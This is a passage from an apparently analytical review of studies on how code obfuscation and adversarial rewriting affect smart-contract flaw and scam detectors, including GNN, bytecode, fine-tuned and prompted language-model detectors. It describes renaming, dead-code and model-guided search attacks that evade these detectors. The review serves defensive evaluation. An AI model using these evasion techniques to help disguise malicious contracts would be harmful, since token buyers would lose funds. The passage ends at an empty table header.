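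Two other results on flaw detection are compatible with a modest average loss. *When ChatGPT Meets Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (2023) reports that obfuscating every identifier made a GPT model of the time worse at four of nine types of flaw but had a limited effect on its average performance. *Pre-Model Representation Failures in GNN-Based Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (Hondi, Nwishienyi and colleagues, 2026) cites a fall in accuracy from 93.8% to 88.3% on obfuscated inputs for GANS-MARL, a detector that Adjei and colleagues published in 2025. The 2026 paper doesn't name the obfuscator or give the number of contracts, so the figure is hard to compare with the others.

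### A detector with a list of variable names

Hondi and colleagues examined how GNNSCVulDetector, a 2020 detector that many later systems built on, handles reentrancy. This is a flaw in which a contract pays out money before updating its records, so the recipient can call back and withdraw again.

GNNSCVulDetector converts the source into a graph. The nodes represent elements such as variables, functions and external calls, and the edges represent relations between them, such as which comes first. A neural network then classifies the graph without receiving the source. The detector reached an F1 of 0.848 on 1,252 validation contracts.

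The program that builds the graph searches for variable names on a hand-written list of 47 entries, one of them a duplicate, and adds a node when it finds a match, with no general analysis of the code.

In their first experiment, Hondi and colleagues took a well-known vulnerable contract, renamed the contract, its functions and its main variable, and added some code that does nothing useful. The graph came out byte-for-byte identical to the original's. They call this a concrete evasion attack, but that doesn't follow. Write x for the original contract, x′ for the rewritten one, G for the graph builder and f for the network. Then

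$$G(x) = G(x') \;\Rightarrow\; f(G(x)) = f(G(x'))$$

The two contracts have identical graphs, so the detector has to give them the same verdict. It either catches both, as a robust detector should, or misses both, in which case the rewriting gained the attacker nothing. Hondi and colleagues do not report the verdict on either contract. The audit contains no pair with identical graphs in which one contract is vulnerable and the other safe. Such a pair would be a real problem, because the detector would have to be wrong about one of them.

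The graphs were also identical partly by chance, because the old and new variable names were both on the list. The second experiment used four contracts with the same flaw but different variable names, including names not on the list. A name that matched an entry exactly gave a graph with five nodes and three edges. A partial match gave a graph of the same size but with a different type of edge. The other two names each gave only three nodes and one edge, and in one of these graphs a node that should have represented a variable matched nothing in the source.

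Renaming could plausibly evade detection this way, because the network receives different graphs for the same flaw. But the experiment examined only the graphs and did not test whether the network missed the flaw. The network might still flag the smaller graphs, for instance if its training data included vulnerable contracts with similarly small ones.

The audit's one confirmed error occurred without renaming, on a small exploitable contract that Hondi and colleagues wrote. They used a variable name from the list so that the list could not be the cause. The builder created a node for the outside caller, who is essential to a reentrancy attack, but no edge connecting it to anything else, and the network labelled the contract safe. Such networks pass information along edges, so an unconnected node has no influence on the rest of the graph. Hondi and colleagues blame the missing edge for the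 error.

They may be right, but they didn't test the explanation directly by adding the edge by hand and running the network again. They compared the missed contract with a vulnerable one that had the edge and that the network classified correctly. That contract came from the training data, where we would expect the network to do well. The network also missed about 14% of the vulnerable contracts in the validation set, so a single miss on a new contract doesn't need a special cause.

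The list is still a useful warning because it makes the detector's input depend on names before any training. Hondi and colleagues checked only this system and say they did not measure how common such failures are. CodeBERT has no such list, so any reliance on names must come from its training.

### Compilation as normalisation

Compilation removes private names, so the two versions of the counter contract compile to the same instructions. A detector that reads only those instructions must give both versions the same verdict, just as one that reads only graphs must when the graphs are identical. Changes to public function names, data flow and control flow can still change the instructions it reads.

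Bytecode has the further advantage that it is always available. According to Zhang and colleagues, only about 2% of Ethereum contracts have public source.

It's possible to normalise source code without compiling it. *Serial Scammers and Attack of the Clones* (2024) describes a way to recognise copies of known scam tokens whose authors have changed the comments, spacing, names or order of the code. A program parses each contract into a syntax tree, which records the structure of the code, and discards the names. It also removes common libraries, which make up 40% to 50% of the code. It then compares the sets of pieces A and B from two contracts by their Jaccard similarity:

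$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

A set has no order, so reordering functions makes little difference. But the method finds clones, and a trap with a new structure would not resemble anything in the collection.

### SMARTCAT and the source obfuscator

SMARTCAT, a detector by Zhang and colleagues, works from bytecode and uses no machine learning. It looks for contracts built for price manipulation, in which an attacker distorts a token's price on an exchange and then trades at the false price. These attacks target other contracts and the exchanges' funds, so the attacking contracts are not malicious in the sense used here.

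SMARTCAT first uses the Gigahorse decompiler to translate a contract's bytecode into a simpler intermediate code. It then works out which functions the contract calls and with what arguments, builds a graph of how tokens move between the calls, and applies fixed rules to the graph. It found 77 of 84 known attack contracts and flagged 2 of 8,000 harmless ones.

Zhang and colleagues needed source code to test SMARTCAT against BiAn, but attackers seldom publish theirs. They reconstructed the source of 20 attack contracts, partly by reverse engineering and partly from published demonstrations of attacks. They then obfuscated the source, compiled it and deployed the contracts on a private copy of the blockchain. SMARTCAT detected all 20, whether the changes were to layout, data flow or both. Its average running time rose from 45.1 seconds to at most 47.5.

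The test used only 20 contracts, so a true miss rate of up to about 14% is still consistent with this result at the 95% level. Success against renamed variables follows almost automatically from compilation. Success against data-flow changes is more informative. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to Gigahorse's tracing of values and to rules about what the token transfers do. But they excluded control-flow obfuscation, which caused problems for existing bytecode tools in Yang and colleagues' study. They also obfuscated only attack contracts, so they did not measure false alarms on obfuscated harmless ones.

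Real attackers' obfuscation did sometimes defeat SMARTCAT, which missed seven of the 84 known attack contracts. Two of the seven calculated at runtime which functions to call, so SMARTCAT could not identify the calls. It missed two others because the decompiler failed, once because the contract was written in a language other than Solidity. Obfuscation can also make alarms harder to check by hand. When Zhang and colleagues ran SMARTCAT on over 770,000 deployed contracts, it flagged 402 that had not yet launched an attack. They examined 20 of these and confirmed 16, but could not decide about the other four, either because the code was obfuscated or because they lacked further information about who had deployed it.

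### Models that learn from bytecode

A model trained on bytecode can also learn superficial patterns, though different ones. Some classifiers of Ponzi contracts, which pay earlier investors with later investors' money, rely on how often each opcode occurs. *Improving the Accuracy of Transaction-Based Ponzi Detection on Ethereum* (2023) describes earlier research on how scammers can change these frequencies through obfuscation. In that research, SADPonzi, a detector that analyses what the code means, was more robust to obfuscation. This evidence is second-hand and lacks figures for the drop in performance, but it is closer to malice detection than most of the other evidence because Ponzi contracts harm their own users.

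The ContractShield results suggest that learned bytecode detectors are not generally more robust than detectors that read source code, and that robustness depends on whether the attacker rewrites the form of code the detector reads. The opcode model lost 4.48 points when BOSC rewrote the bytecode, and CodeBERT lost 4.76 when BiAn rewrote the source.

However, if a contract author rewrites the bytecode directly, the published source will no longer compile to the deployed instructions. The contract would then normally fail verification, and some buyers may avoid unverified tokens. An author who wants the verified label has to obfuscate the source instead, and the compiler may undo part of that obfuscation.

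In *ScamDetect*, De Rosa, Felber and Schiavoni (2025) set out a plan for detecting malicious contracts in obfuscated bytecode. Their earlier system, PhishingHook, compared 16 models that used bytecode and opcodes, with an average accuracy of about 90% on a dataset with 7,000 phishing contracts. They consider such detectors vulnerable to obfuscation. In a first phase of about six months, they planned to replace opcode sequences with control-flow graphs and train five types of graph network on them. They planned to spend the following two years extending the method to blockchains with other instruction sets.

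The plan contains no results. The ContractShield figures mildly support it, since the model that used control-flow graphs lost 3.30 points under BOSC, slightly less than the opcode model. But it scored lower than the opcode model both before and after obfuscation. Control-flow obfuscation also changes the graph, so switching from opcodes to graphs does not automatically protect a detector against it.

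Compilation also discards information that would help a detector. In *The Deception Delta*, Schefold (2026) gave 22 prompted language models the raw bytecode of 13 purpose-built contracts, with no decompiler or other tools. The models recognised a hidden mechanism for taking users' funds in 41.0% of runs on plainly written contracts and in 21.0% of runs on contracts designed to mislead. They missed the mechanism in most runs even without any deception, so removing misleading variable names does little to help a language model working alone if it can't follow the instructions.

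### FinDet and the verified label

*Revealing Adversarial Smart Contracts through Semantic Interpretation and Uncertainty Estimation* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) presents FinDet, a system that detects contracts that attack other contracts. The study excluded rug pulls. Decompiled code was too long for typical models in 87% of cases. To make the bytecode easier for a language model to understand, FinDet uses fixed templates to turn it into short English descriptions of what the contract does and under which conditions. A prompted model, DeepSeek-V3 in the main tests, summarises these descriptions and estimates how likely the contract is to be an attack.

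Liu and colleagues evaluated FinDet on 455 attack contracts and 20,000 harmless ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each group, was 0.9374. The score stayed exactly the same in what they call an obfuscation test.

The test didn't change any code, though. Liu and colleagues imagined an attacker who exploits a weakness in verification to publish harmless-looking source that doesn't match the bytecode. They simulated this by changing only the verified-source label, which they set to "true" for the attack contracts. FinDet doesn't use that label, so its verdicts could not change.

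Two older detectors in the comparison had learned from features that included the verified-source label. With the bytecode unchanged, Lookahead's miss rate on the attack contracts rose from 35.16% to 59.56%, and Skyeye's from 18.68% to 21.32%. Lookahead had evidently learned to treat verified source as a sign that a contract was benign, which worked on ordinary test data but was easy to fake. A classifier that reads source could come to rely on names in the same way, though Skyeye's much smaller increase suggests that the effect can vary a lot between models trained for the same task.

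How well FinDet would handle rewritten code is an open question. One of its prompts includes a statement that attack contracts often hide their logic in unnamed or obfuscated functions, followed by the number of functions whose names FinDet could not identify. Renaming public functions could therefore make FinDet more likely to flag contracts, including harmless ones. It already flags 4.83% of harmless contracts at its normal threshold, compared with 0.14% for Lookahead. Zhang and colleagues put the number of new Ethereum contracts at about 39,000 a day. If nearly all of them are harmless, FinDet would raise close to 1,900 false alarms daily. A stricter threshold would reduce that number but cause FinDet to miss more attacks.

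## Fine-tuned code models tested on rewritten programs in other languages

Since 2019, many studies have tested code models on rewritten Java, C and Python programs, but few have done so for Solidity. The tasks include finding flaws, naming functions and recognising when two programs do the same thing. None of the tasks is detecting malicious Solidity, but contract classifiers build on several of the models tested.

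### Early experiments with renaming

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) produced such examples for code2vec, a model that predicts the name of a Java method from its body. Given a method that sorts an array, code2vec predicted the name "sort" with a probability of 98.54%. They then changed the method in two ways that still left it sorting the array. When they renamed a single variable, the model predicted "contains" with a probability of 99.97%. When they instead added an unused variable, it predicted "escape".

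Yefet and colleagues measured robustness as the share of methods the model originally named correctly that it still named correctly after every attempted change. Code2vec was 6.0% robust when information from inside the model guided the choice of the new variable name, compared with 34.1% when the names were random and the number of attempts was the same.

Two graph networks did much better than code2vec under guided renaming, at 58.0% and 83.6%. Yefet and colleagues list the number of possible answers as one likely reason. The graph networks had to fill a gap in C# code with the right variable from at most five candidates, whereas code2vec chooses among about 200,000 method names. A contract classifier has only two possible answers, so code2vec's 6.0% is probably a poor guide to how it would do.

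Du, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code*, compared five methods of producing adversarial examples. Four rename identifiers, and the fifth makes small changes to statements. They tested the methods on CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART, each fine-tuned to find flaws, recognise clones (programs that do the same thing) and summarise code in English. A method succeeded on a program if it turned a model's correct answer into a wrong one. Average success rates ranged from 12.12% to 57.83%.

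The average success rate across models and approaches varied by task, from 22.62% for finding flaws and 24.39% for recognising clones to 52.25% for summaries. CodeBERT had 98.70% accuracy as a flaw detector on the ordinary test, but the five approaches made it misclassify between 4.23% and 57.12% of the programs. These misclassifications include false alarms on harmless programs as well as missed flaws, so the percentages aren't miss rates. The programs came from a Java test suite for evaluating flaw detectors, and results on everyday code could differ.

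The two approaches with the highest average success also produced the least natural code, with more changed names and less resemblance to the original. An approach that picked names to suit the surrounding code stayed closer to the original but had an average success rate of only 20.32%. Du and colleagues suggest that unnatural names may make a program unlike the code the model learned from. The trade-off could matter for scam tokens, because an author who publishes source code to win buyers' trust has a reason to keep it looking normal.

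### Fixed and searched rewriting

These experiments searched for a rewrite that would fool a particular model. Other studies apply a fixed set of changes to every program, regardless of which model they are testing. The two designs measure different things. Write x for a program, y for the right answer, f for the model, t for a fixed rewrite and R(x) for the set of rewrites that a search may use. The shares of programs that the model gets right are

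$$A_{\text{fixed}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}[f(t(x)) = y]\right], \qquad A_{\text{searched}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{x' \in R(x)} \mathbb{1}[f(x') = y]\right]$$

The minimum is 0 if the model gets even one rewrite in the set wrong. If the set includes the fixed rewrite, the searched figure can't be higher than the fixed one, and it is usually lower. Suppose the model had an independent 5% chance of getting each rewrite wrong. A fixed test would show 95% robustness, but after 100 attempts per program, the model would still be right on every rewrite for only 0.6% of programs. Real rewrites of one program are not independent, so the gap is normally smaller.

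A real search also tries only part of the set, so a better one might find failures it missed. The most successful approach in the comparison by Du and colleagues queried the model about 1,600 times per program on average.

Figures from the two kinds of study are therefore not directly comparable. Searched studies often start from programs that the model got right, so the starting score is 100% by construction. Fixed studies usually report the change in accuracy or F1 over a whole test set, where new errors and lucky corrections partly cancel out. The fixed design is suited to testing a detector against developers who obfuscate their code without a particular detector in mind, and the searched design to testing it against an author who can query it repeatedly before deploying a contract.

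The result of a search also depends heavily on which changes it may use. *Auto-SPT* (Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2025) tested clone detectors on Python programs. The detectors assign each pair of programs a distance, from 0 for clones to 1 for unrelated programs. For each program, a search looked for the working variant that the detector placed farthest from the original. With an older implementation of common changes such as renaming, the average distance was 0.243 for CodeBERT and 0.092 for GraphCodeBERT. With 20 new kinds of change designed by a language model, the averages were 0.947 and 0.721, so GraphCodeBERT would have seemed far more robust than it was if tested only with the older set.

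Fixed tests can also overstate robustness. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), an agent's success rate fell from 63.3% to 49.7% under six synthetic code changes, and to 36.8% under changes modelled on real software development.

### Whether all fine-tuned models are fragile

Not every fine-tuned code model breaks when someone rewrites its input. The best example comes from Li, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*. They applied four fixed kinds of change to conditions, loops and comparisons in 23,144 C and C++ functions, one place at a time, which gave 48,182 variants. The performance of UniXcoder, a model about the size of CodeBERT, fell by only 0.1% on average. Other models lost more. Averaged over the models, the mildest kind of change reduced performance by 1.3% and the most damaging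 by 15.8%.

So a fine-tuned model can be stable under some rewrites, but UniXcoder's performance was modest to begin with. On the original functions, its balanced accuracy was 74.62%, and fewer than 8% of the functions it flagged were vulnerable. The 0.1% is also a net figure, and it gives more weight to functions with more places to change, because they produced more variants.

Li and colleagues tested renaming separately from the four changes. They replaced all variable names, parameter names and strings with neutral placeholders, and balanced accuracy fell by only 1% on average. The models raised fewer false alarms but missed more flaws. This suggests that names matter less to flaw detectors than one might expect from the code2vec results. However, misleading names could do more harm than placeholders, because they add false information, while placeholders only remove information.

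Formatting could matter more than names. PDBERT, the best small model in the study, lost about 6.9% when the researchers removed line breaks from its input, because its training data had kept them. Deploying a detector with slightly different pre-processing could therefore lower its accuracy even without an attacker.

Rewriting a program can slightly improve flaw detection. *LLMxCPG* (2025) describes a flaw detector that works on relevant slices of code. On one dataset, its F1 rose by 2.10% after four kinds of change to the code.

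Evidence from clone detection is less reassuring. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*, tested 14 detectors with 51 kinds of fixed change. Excluding the prompted models, 25 combinations of detector and dataset started with an F1 above 90%, and 21 of them lost at least ten points when the researchers applied all 51 kinds together. More editing did not always cause a larger loss. In some cases the detector still ranked pairs well but its scores had shifted relative to the threshold, so a new threshold could recover part of the loss. In others the ranking had deteriorated, which changing the threshold would not fix.

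A model that is robust on one task may not be robust on another. *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025) tested models that infer who wrote a program. Rewriting the programs caused errors in UniXcoder more often than in CodeBERT, the opposite of what the flaw-detection results suggest. But authorship is a special case, because a rewrite can remove the stylistic habits that identify the author.

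### How training on rewritten code works

The usual remedy is to include rewritten programs in the training data. A developer runs a tool on labelled programs that changes their text but not their behaviour. Each rewritten copy keeps its original's label, since it still has the same flaw or trap. The model then trains on both originals and copies. A wrong answer on a copy raises the loss even when the model classifies the original correctly, so training discourages the model from relying on whatever the tool changed.

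In one version of this, Yefet and colleagues generated the copies during training and chose them to be difficult for the model as it stood. If J is the ordinary loss, θ the model's weights and x′ the rewritten copy of x, training minimises

$$J(\theta, x, y) + J(\theta, x', y)$$

This made training about three times slower. Robustness to guided renaming rose from 6.0% to 68.8%, but the model became somewhat less accurate on ordinary code. On methods that the original code2vec had named correctly, which gave it an F1 of 100 by definition, the new model scored 94.98. A variant that took less compute, with a single final round of training on rewritten copies only, did worse on both measures, with 13.6% robustness and an F1 of 85.12.

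They also trained a model with every variable name replaced by the same placeholder. This normalisation makes the model completely robust to variable renaming because it never receives the names. Its F1 was 90.40. The drop in F1 would probably be smaller for flaw detection, where placeholders made very little difference to the models that Li and colleagues tested.

The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes adding automatically obfuscated malicious code to the training set. It warns that this kind of training can make a model worse on ordinary code and may not prepare it for new kinds of rewriting. For malice detection, the developer also needs to include obfuscated harmless code, because otherwise the model could simply learn to flag obfuscation.

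### Whether the training generalises

Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, tested this second risk systematically. They used six flaw detectors, two datasets and 11 kinds of behaviour-preserving change. Write s(A, B) for the score of a model trained on data A and tested on data B, and let the subscript k mean that the data have undergone change k. The share of the lost score that training on the same change restores is

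$$\frac{s(\text{Tr}_k, \text{Te}_k) - s(\text{Tr}, \text{Te}_k)}{s(\text{Tr}, \text{Te}) - s(\text{Tr}, \text{Te}_k)}$$

Training and testing on the same kind of change improved performance by an average of 69.0% on one dataset and 66.2% on the other. Training on one kind of change and testing on another lowered performance further, by 30.2% and 77.5%. These percentages seem to be relative to the performance originally lost. In an invented example using the first dataset's percentages, if rewriting lowers a score from 0.90 to 0.80, training on the same change brings it back to about 0.87, and training on a different change lowers it to about 0.77.

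The models had apparently learned to handle particular edits without getting better at following what the code does. In another experiment that supports this, Risse and Böhme collected 26,200 C functions, half of them vulnerable and the other half repaired versions of the same functions. Models with ordinary training did worse than guessing, on average, at telling the two halves apart. A detector should keep its verdict when only the text changes and switch it when someone repairs the flaw. Tests that use only behaviour-preserving changes can't show whether it switches, and a detector that ignored most of the code would do well on them.

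Hooda and colleagues found that training on altered programs may generalise poorly even within one kind of change. They fine-tuned CodeBERT on programs altered by four simple kinds of change, using either the older implementation or a stronger one of their own. Training with the older implementation helped most against that same implementation, and only a little against the stronger one or the 20 new kinds of change. Training with the stronger implementation protected against both implementations, but only slightly against the new kinds. Stronger training examples seem to cover weaker ones of the same kind, but a developer can't know in advance which kinds an attacker will use.

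### Contrastive training

Contrastive training works on a model's internal representations rather than its verdicts. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *ContraBERT*, applied it to CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT before any fine-tuning. For each function and its comment, a program creates an altered version, for instance with renamed variables, reordered statements or a reworded comment. The model turns the original into a vector q, and a slowly updated copy of the model turns the altered version into a vector k₊. The vectors k₁ to kₙ belong to other functions, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences. The loss is

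$$-\log \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_{+}/\tau)}{\exp(q \cdot k_{+}/\tau) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp(q \cdot k_i/\tau)}$$

The loss is small when the two versions of a function lie close together and far from the 65,536 others held at any time. The model also continues to predict hidden tokens, as in CodeBERT's original training.

Liu and colleagues tested original and contrastive models on clone detection. They took programs that a model had handled correctly and renamed up to eight variables in each. With eight renamed, accuracy fell to about 0.4 for the original models and about 0.65 for the contrastive ones.

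But most of this gain seems to come from training on renamed variables. When Liu and colleagues left variable renaming out of the contrastive training and kept all the other alterations, the version built on CodeBERT scored 0.291, below the original CodeBERT. The comparison is rough because each model started from a different set of programs, the ones it already handled correctly. The result still fits Risse and Böhme's finding about training on one change and testing on another.

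This makes it harder to explain why UniXcoder did so well. Li and colleagues suggest that contrastive training during pre-training made the model stable, which is plausible, but they did not train a version without it to check. ContraBERT's renaming test also involved no fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much of the robustness would remain after fine-tuning the model to detect flaws or scams.

One of ContraBERT's alterations deletes a random line from a function and still treats the result as a match for the original, which would be risky for contracts. A single line may contain all the malicious logic in a token, so training a model to represent the versions with and without that line similarly could teach it to overlook the line. For ContractLens, by contrast, Miao and colleagues accepted a layer only if deleting the malicious logic clearly changed the layer's output.

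### Input features and robustness in compiled programs

A model's robustness also depends on the information it receives. Uhm, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Fool Me If You Can*, examined six models that judge whether two pieces of compiled code do the same thing. They applied eight kinds of change to 620 compiled programs to produce 9,565 variants. The table shows recall, the share of matching pairs that a model recognises, before and after two groups of changes: small edits to instructions within a function, and reordering of the blocks that make up a function.

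| Model | Main input | Instruction edits | Block reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genius | control-flow graph | 0.943 → 0.564 | 0.952 → 0.907 |
| Gemini | control-flow graph | 0.886 → 0.554 | 0.905 → 0.857 |
| Asm2Vec | random paths through the graph | 0.819 → 0.733 | 0.698 → 0.687 |
| SAFE | instructions, with little weight on order | 0.782 → 0.509 | 0.762 → 0.695 |
| Trex | instructions and approximate execution traces | 0.905 → 0.831 | 0.897 → 0.861 |
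| BinShot | instruction sequence | 0.953 → 0.271 | 0.972 → 0.036 |

BinShot has the highest recall on unaltered code and by far the lowest after block reordering. Its input is the sequence of instructions, without the graph of how the blocks connect. Genius and Gemini receive that graph, so reordering hardly affects them. But when the researchers restructured the control flow, recall fell by 0.673 for Genius and 0.611 for Gemini, and relatively little for BinShot.

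Uhm and colleagues conclude that robustness depends heavily on pre-processing, model design and choice of features. The models differ in all of these at once, so the experiment can't isolate their separate effects. Still, the models' failures correspond closely to the inputs they use. This fits the ContractShield results, where performance dropped differently for each type of input.

Changes to code can also cause false matches. Uhm and colleagues made BinShot match unrelated functions by adding instructions that never run. At the largest size they allowed, this worked in at least 98.9% of cases for each of ten target functions. The equivalent for a contract scanner would be classifying malicious code as harmless, although a similarity model and a malice classifier may fail differently.

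### What may carry over to Solidity

Training on rewritten code probably generalises poorly for Solidity too. It did for C functions and Python programs, in flaw detection and clone detection, and nothing about Solidity seems likely to change that. If a developer trained SmartIntentV2 on one obfuscator's output, a good score on that output would be little evidence of how well the detector handles another obfuscator's.

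The size of the losses in other languages is much harder to apply to Solidity. CodeBERT was pre-trained on over eight million functions in Java, Python, Ruby, Go, PHP and JavaScript, but no Solidity. SmartIntentV2's developers adapted it with 16,000 contracts. With less Solidity to learn from, a model may depend more on familiar names and templates, so rewriting could do more damage than in Java or C. This is a guess, because none of these studies measured how robustness changes with the amount of training data. Rewritten copies would enlarge a small training set without adding new kinds of trap.

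Heavy code reuse also complicates the comparison, and it probably makes ordinary tests of Solidity classifiers too easy. Li and colleagues split their data by date to keep duplicated code out of the test set, and the small models' balanced accuracy still fell by about 5.9% on newly collected functions. Rewriting a contract would disguise any copying, so a lower score could mean that the model no longer recognised a template, even if it had never followed the logic. To distinguish this from a failure to follow the rewritten code, an experimenter would have to remove near-duplicates before splitting the data.

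A working token must keep its standard function names, so a classifier can rely on them being present. A scammer can still rename local variables, and renaming just one was enough in the 2019 experiments on Java. Contracts are also much longer than the single functions in most of these tests, so they give a scammer more names to change. Du and colleagues found that attacks generally succeeded more often on programs with more names.

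## Prompted language models and coding agents tested on obfuscated code

Prompted language models don't train on a fixed set of labelled contracts, so they might handle rewritten code better than fine-tuned classifiers, although they may still rely on names and comments. Nearly all tests of prompted models on obfuscated source use vulnerable code rather than malicious code. GPT-4.1's F1 of 0.56 for detecting malicious intent, for instance, came from unaltered contracts.

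### An early test with ChatGPT

*When ChatGPT Meets Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* tested GPT-4 on 142 vulnerable contracts from SmartBugs, a public collection. GPT-4 had to identify which of nine types of flaw each contract contained. A contract with one type of flaw served as a negative example for the others, so the test also measured false alarms. On average, GPT-4 found 88.2% of the flaws of each type, but only 22.6% of its reports were correct.

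Disguising identifiers lowered F1 only slightly on average, from 33.8% to 32.2%, but F1 for individual types of flaw changed greatly in both directions. It rose from 49.8% to 64.2% for reentrancy and fell from 57.0% to 35.0% for predictable random numbers. Four types of flaw became harder to detect according to the paper's text, but five according to its table.

Some of these changes may be noise. The researchers also ran GPT-4 five times on each of 50 unaltered contracts with the same prompt, and all five answers agreed for only 29 of them. Because answers vary this much on unaltered code, a single comparison before and after rewriting can't show that the rewriting caused every change.

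Misleading code seemed to reduce detection more than disguised names did. When the contracts included a reference to a safety library they never used, the GPT model missed 6 of the 14 arithmetic flaws it had previously caught. In a similar experiment that added a check to contracts with access-control flaws, it missed 11 of 15. The second result is harder to interpret because the paper doesn't say whether the check protected the vulnerable functions. If it did, the flaw was gone and the model was right not to report it.

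### The design of the systematic study

The broadest test is the December 2025 study by Li and colleagues (not the Li and colleagues who tested UniXcoder), who also defined the three classes of obfuscation. They collected 565 vulnerable files: 128 Solidity contracts, 143 files in C, 84 in C++ and 210 in Python. They grouped their 19 techniques into 12 rewritings, some combining several techniques, and applied each rewriting to every file.

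Fifteen models from the OpenAI, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama families then reported the flaws they found in each version. Another language model graded each report by comparing it with the flaw the dataset listed for the file.

| Score | What the model reported | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no flaw | failure |
| 2 | one or more flaws, but not the listed one | failure |
| 3 | the listed flaw and nothing else | success |
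| 4 | the listed flaw along with others | success |

On this scale, a downgrade is a drop from 3 or 4 to 1 or 2, and an upgrade is the reverse. Other moves, such as from 3 to 4, count as no change.

The scale is lenient about false alarms, since a model that listed every known type of flaw for every file would always score 4. The paper states at one point that scores of 3 and 4 also require the right location, but its definition of the scale mentions only the type.

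The grader, Llama 3.3 70B, was one of the 15 models tested, so it also graded its own reports. Li and colleagues validated it on only 100 selected cases, while the study had roughly 110,000 reports.

### Changed verdicts on Solidity

With 128 contracts, 15 models and 12 rewritings, there are 23,040 comparisons for Solidity. Li and colleagues counted 2,475 downgrades (10.7%), and upgrades in 8.1% of cases, or about 1,870. If s is the share of flaws the models found in the original contracts, d the share of downgrades and u the share of upgrades, the share found after obfuscation is

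$$s' = s - d + u$$

The models' published scores on the original contracts average 0.583, so s′ is about 0.583 − 0.107 + 0.081 = 0.557. The net loss is 2.6 points, or about 600 cases. But obfuscation changed around 4,300 verdicts, which is nearly one in five and roughly seven times the net loss. Comparing only the average scores before and after would therefore make obfuscation appear to matter much less than it does.

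Dividing the downgrades by the flaws that models had found, and the upgrades by those they had missed, gives

$$\frac{d}{s} = \frac{0.107}{0.583} \approx 18\%, \qquad \frac{u}{1-s} = \frac{0.081}{0.417} \approx 19\%$$

After obfuscation, the models missed about 18% of the flaws they had previously found and found about 19% of those they had missed. If obfuscation mainly hid flaws, we would expect the first figure to be clearly higher. The similar rates suggest that many verdicts were already unstable and that almost any edit to the text could have reversed them.

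Li and colleagues offer a different explanation for the upgrades, that obfuscation removes misleading surface cues and makes the models focus on the flaw itself. That may happen in some cases, but the study can't show it without a control that measures how often verdicts change after a trivial edit, such as an added blank line. The researchers set the models' temperature, which controls randomness, close to zero. This makes a model's answers to the same input more repeatable, but a small change in the input can still produce a different answer.

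The effect also varies between models. The table gives the share of the 128 contracts in which each model found the listed flaw, with the lowest and highest scores across the rewritings.

| Model | Original | Lowest after obfuscation | Highest after obfuscation |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
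| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest score on the original contracts, and no obfuscation raised its score. Its worst score on obfuscated code was still higher than GPT-4o's score on unaltered code. The choice of model would matter more here than whether the contract was obfuscated.

Average scores differed modestly between classes of obfuscation. The model o3-mini averaged 0.83 after layout changes, 0.88 after data-flow changes and 0.82 after control-flow changes, while DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.81, 0.81 and 0.78 respectively. Scores often varied more within a class. For example, the layout class includes both o3-mini's lowest score and one of its highest.

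The original contracts in SmartBugs may have been too easy. The collection includes teaching examples, and one contract with a missing access check is named Unprotected. Renaming it removes a strong hint that real contracts would rarely contain. The collection had also been public for several years when Li and colleagues ran their tests, so some of the models may have been trained on the contracts and their labels.

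### Solidity compared with other languages

Li and colleagues conclude that Solidity is the most sensitive of the four languages because it has the highest rates of both downgrades and upgrades. They suggest that the models were trained on too little Solidity. But a downgrade can only occur when a model found the flaw in the original file, and the models found far more flaws in Solidity than in the other languages. The last column below therefore divides the downgrades by the average score on the original files.

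| Language | Found in originals | Downgrades | Upgrades | Share of found flaws lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solidity | 58% | 10.7% | 8.1% | 18% |
| C++ | 19% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 48% |
| C | 15% | 8.4% | 7.1% | 58% |
| Python | 17% | 7.5% | 6.7% | 44% |

Solidity is the least sensitive of the four languages by this measure, but not necessarily because the models understood it better. The contracts average 35 lines, compared with 172 to 256 for the other languages, and have nine types of flaw instead of dozens. Many of the correct answers in C were also probably lucky guesses, which almost any edit could undo. Still, these figures don't support the idea that a shortage of Solidity in training makes prompted models especially fragile.

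### Detection or suspicion

Li and colleagues also used a simpler score, which counted a report as a success if it named any flaw. By this measure, obfuscation rarely hurt detection and often seemed to help. Qwen2.5-14B flagged 39% of the original C files as vulnerable, and 80% of the same files without their original identifiers. All 12 rewritings raised its score, to between 63% and 90%. They conclude that models can often confirm that a flaw exists even after heavy obfuscation.

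The experiment can't support that conclusion because every file in it was vulnerable, so a model that simply flagged strange-looking code more often would also score higher. Qwen2.5-14B still identified the listed flaw in fewer than 30% of the C files after obfuscation, so most of its extra reports were about something else. If it would have flagged obfuscated harmless files just as often, the apparent improvement is a rise in false alarms.

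For Solidity, the simple score is even less informative. The models reported some flaw in 94% to 100% of the original contracts, so the score has almost no room to improve. The models might also never call any contract safe.

A smaller study did include harmless code. Böke and Torka (2025), in *Digital Camouflage*, gave GPT-4o, Gemini Flash 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 a set of 40 C functions, 20 vulnerable and 20 secure. They compiled the functions into LLVM IR, an intermediate language that many compilers use on the way from source code to machine instructions, and applied four obfuscation techniques there, mostly of the control-flow class. Each model judged every function three times, and the majority answer counted. The published rates correspond to these counts:

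| Model | Vulnerable functions missed, before → after | Secure functions flagged, before → after |
|---|---|---|
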